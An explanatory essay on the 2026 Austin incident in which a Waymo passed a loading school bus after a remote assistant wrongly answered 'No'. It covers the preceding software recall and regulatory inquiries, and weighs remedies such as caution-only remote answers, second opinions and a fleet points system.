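At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up pupils in clear weather and daylight on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. It had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The road has a 35 mph limit and two through lanes in each direction, with a turning lane but no physical divider. On such a road, Texas law requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop and stay stopped.

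NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next, from video evidence. An empty Waymo coming the other way, in the left eastbound through lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo's software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the right eastbound lane. The assistant, in Novi, replied "No".

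The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles, five of them with human drivers, passed the bus without a crash.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the findings in its title, because the investigators had not yet determined the probable cause. They have not said why the assistant answered "No". Markey's report raises the possibility that the assistant lacked an American licence or was looking at an outdated picture. Lacking a licence is possible but not the most likely explanation for someone based in Michigan. An outdated picture would require a long delay, since the bus already had its signals on when the Waymo stopped. The assistant may have misread the video, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading.

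### The recall and the incidents after it

This incident followed many similar ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo in Atlanta drove round a stopped school bus while pupils were getting off. By late November, Austin's school district, Austin ISD (2025), had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year.

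Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August the company changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

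In rulebook terms, the software wrongly ranked courtesy to the bus above the safety of the children boarding it. Waymo corrected this in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have had the new software.

That excuse does not apply to later incidents. The school district's video from 1 December shows a Waymo passing a bus whose red lights had been on for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 incidents, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

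On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and the total number of incidents is confidential.

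Only one of these incidents is publicly known to have involved a remote answer.

| Incident | After the fix? | Remote answer |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, autumn 2025 | No | None mentioned in NHTSA's description |
| The 12 citations covered by the recall | No, or during its introduction | None mentioned; Waymo blames the software |
| Austin, 1 December 2025 | Yes | Not known |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Yes | Yes, and it was wrong |
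| Austin, 14 January 2026 | Yes | Not known |
| Other incidents in the 2026 query | Mostly | Not known |

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and to hand over video of any remote involvement in each incident. No answer is public, so it is unclear whether remote staff played a part in many of these incidents or in just the one.

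Waymo responded to the new query by saying it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of the period, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, whereas the reports from Atlanta depended on people noticing violations as they happened.

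### How a wrong answer got through

The Austin case involved no conflict between law and morals. The traffic code required the car to wait, and so would almost any moral view, because children were boarding and waiting would have caused very little inconvenience. The car was correctly waiting until the remote assistant's answer led it to proceed.

The assistant was also answering a question of fact. The code was clear and the scene was ordinary, so the case lacked the vague rule or unforeseen situation that makes human judgement appealing. The November fix had made waiting for the bus a higher priority than keeping out of its way. The assistant bypassed that ranking by answering "No", which meant that there was no active school bus to wait for.

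For the same reason, the car's ability to refuse advice gave little protection. Software can reject a suggestion that contradicts something it has detected, such as a person in the path, but it is much less able to reject an answer about something it was unsure of. The lane ahead of the Waymo was apparently clear, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong. The final limit in the sketch of a trained layer has a similar weakness, because it would have worked only if the software had detected that the bus's signals were on.

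Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, rejects the description of remote staff as advisers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and says that this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. Waymo calls the person's contribution "just one additional input", but Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer.

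His argument is partly about the meaning of "driver", but it has practical consequences for licensing and liability. It also fits the Austin case better than Waymo's account does, because the car was stationary and set off after a person gave a one-word answer.

### Making a wrong answer less dangerous

The two possible mistakes in Austin had very different costs. A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. A wrong "No" could have killed a child. If p is the chance that a "No" is wrong, H the expected harm of passing a loading bus and D the cost of an unnecessary wait, the car should act on the "No" only if:

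p × H < (1 − p) × D

Suppose passing a bus that is loading passengers is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should then go only if the chance that the bus is loading is below about 1 in 1,000. A remote assistant who glances at video all day may not be that reliable, and no company has published figures showing that its staff are.

The safest remedy is for the car to accept only answers that make it more cautious. A remote assistant could tell the car to keep waiting for a school bus, but could not clear it to pass while the software still classified the signals as possibly active. This would have prevented the Austin breach. The car would occasionally wait a long time behind a bus that had broken down with its lights flashing, but roadside staff could resolve this.

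The same restriction would make remote assistance useless behind the double-parked van, where the car is already waiting and needs help to get moving. The restriction therefore suits rules that require a stop to protect people, in situations where the wait usually ends by itself, such as at school buses and red lights. At the van, the remote assistant could still release the car if the software's own checks on oncoming traffic allowed it.

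A second opinion is a weaker remedy but applies more widely. If each assistant is wrong once in 50 answers and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in 2,500. But two people looking at the same poor video will often make the same mistake. If half of each person's errors came from causes that would mislead anyone, both would be wrong about once in 100, only half as often as one person alone. At a minimum, the second assistant should not see the first one's answer.

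The question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" could also be clearer, because "No" can mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Waymo could ask about the bus, the lights and the stop arms separately, and offer a "cannot tell" answer that would keep the car in place. The software could then compare each answer with its own detections.

Companies emphasize training most. Motional's training takes about 60 days. May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into practice simulations, counsels the person responsible, and dismisses people whose errors persist. It also requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks. Better training and shorter shifts should reduce errors, but a company still needs to know how many remain, which it could measure by mixing recorded scenes with known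 answers into the real requests.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, an article on the wider inquiry, Koopman proposes what a company should do while its fix is still unproven. Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend service during the times when pupils were being picked up and dropped off, and Waymo refused. Koopman mentions less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. He wants the process for deciding when cars must stop operating to be more transparent and to include people outside the company.

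Waymo had a case for continuing its service. It said in December 2025 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, and cited a much lower rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians. Suspending the service would have moved some passengers into cars driven by people, who commit the vast majority of the thousands of stop-arm violations in Austin but also do the vast majority of the driving. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A proper comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for its figure.

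Whatever the comparison shows, avoiding school buses for two short periods a day would have been a small burden on Waymo. The company's confidence in its November update was also premature, which is a good reason not to let a company decide alone whether its fix has worked.

Koopman also suggests adapting the points system that states use for human drivers. Repeated dangerous breaches would force a fleet to stop operating or keep it out of certain situations. California's freeway ban had a similar effect, but the regulator imposed it case by case. Under a points system, a company would know in advance how many breaches would trigger a restriction. The system could also count the Austin breach against Waymo whether the mistake came from the software or from the person in Michigan.
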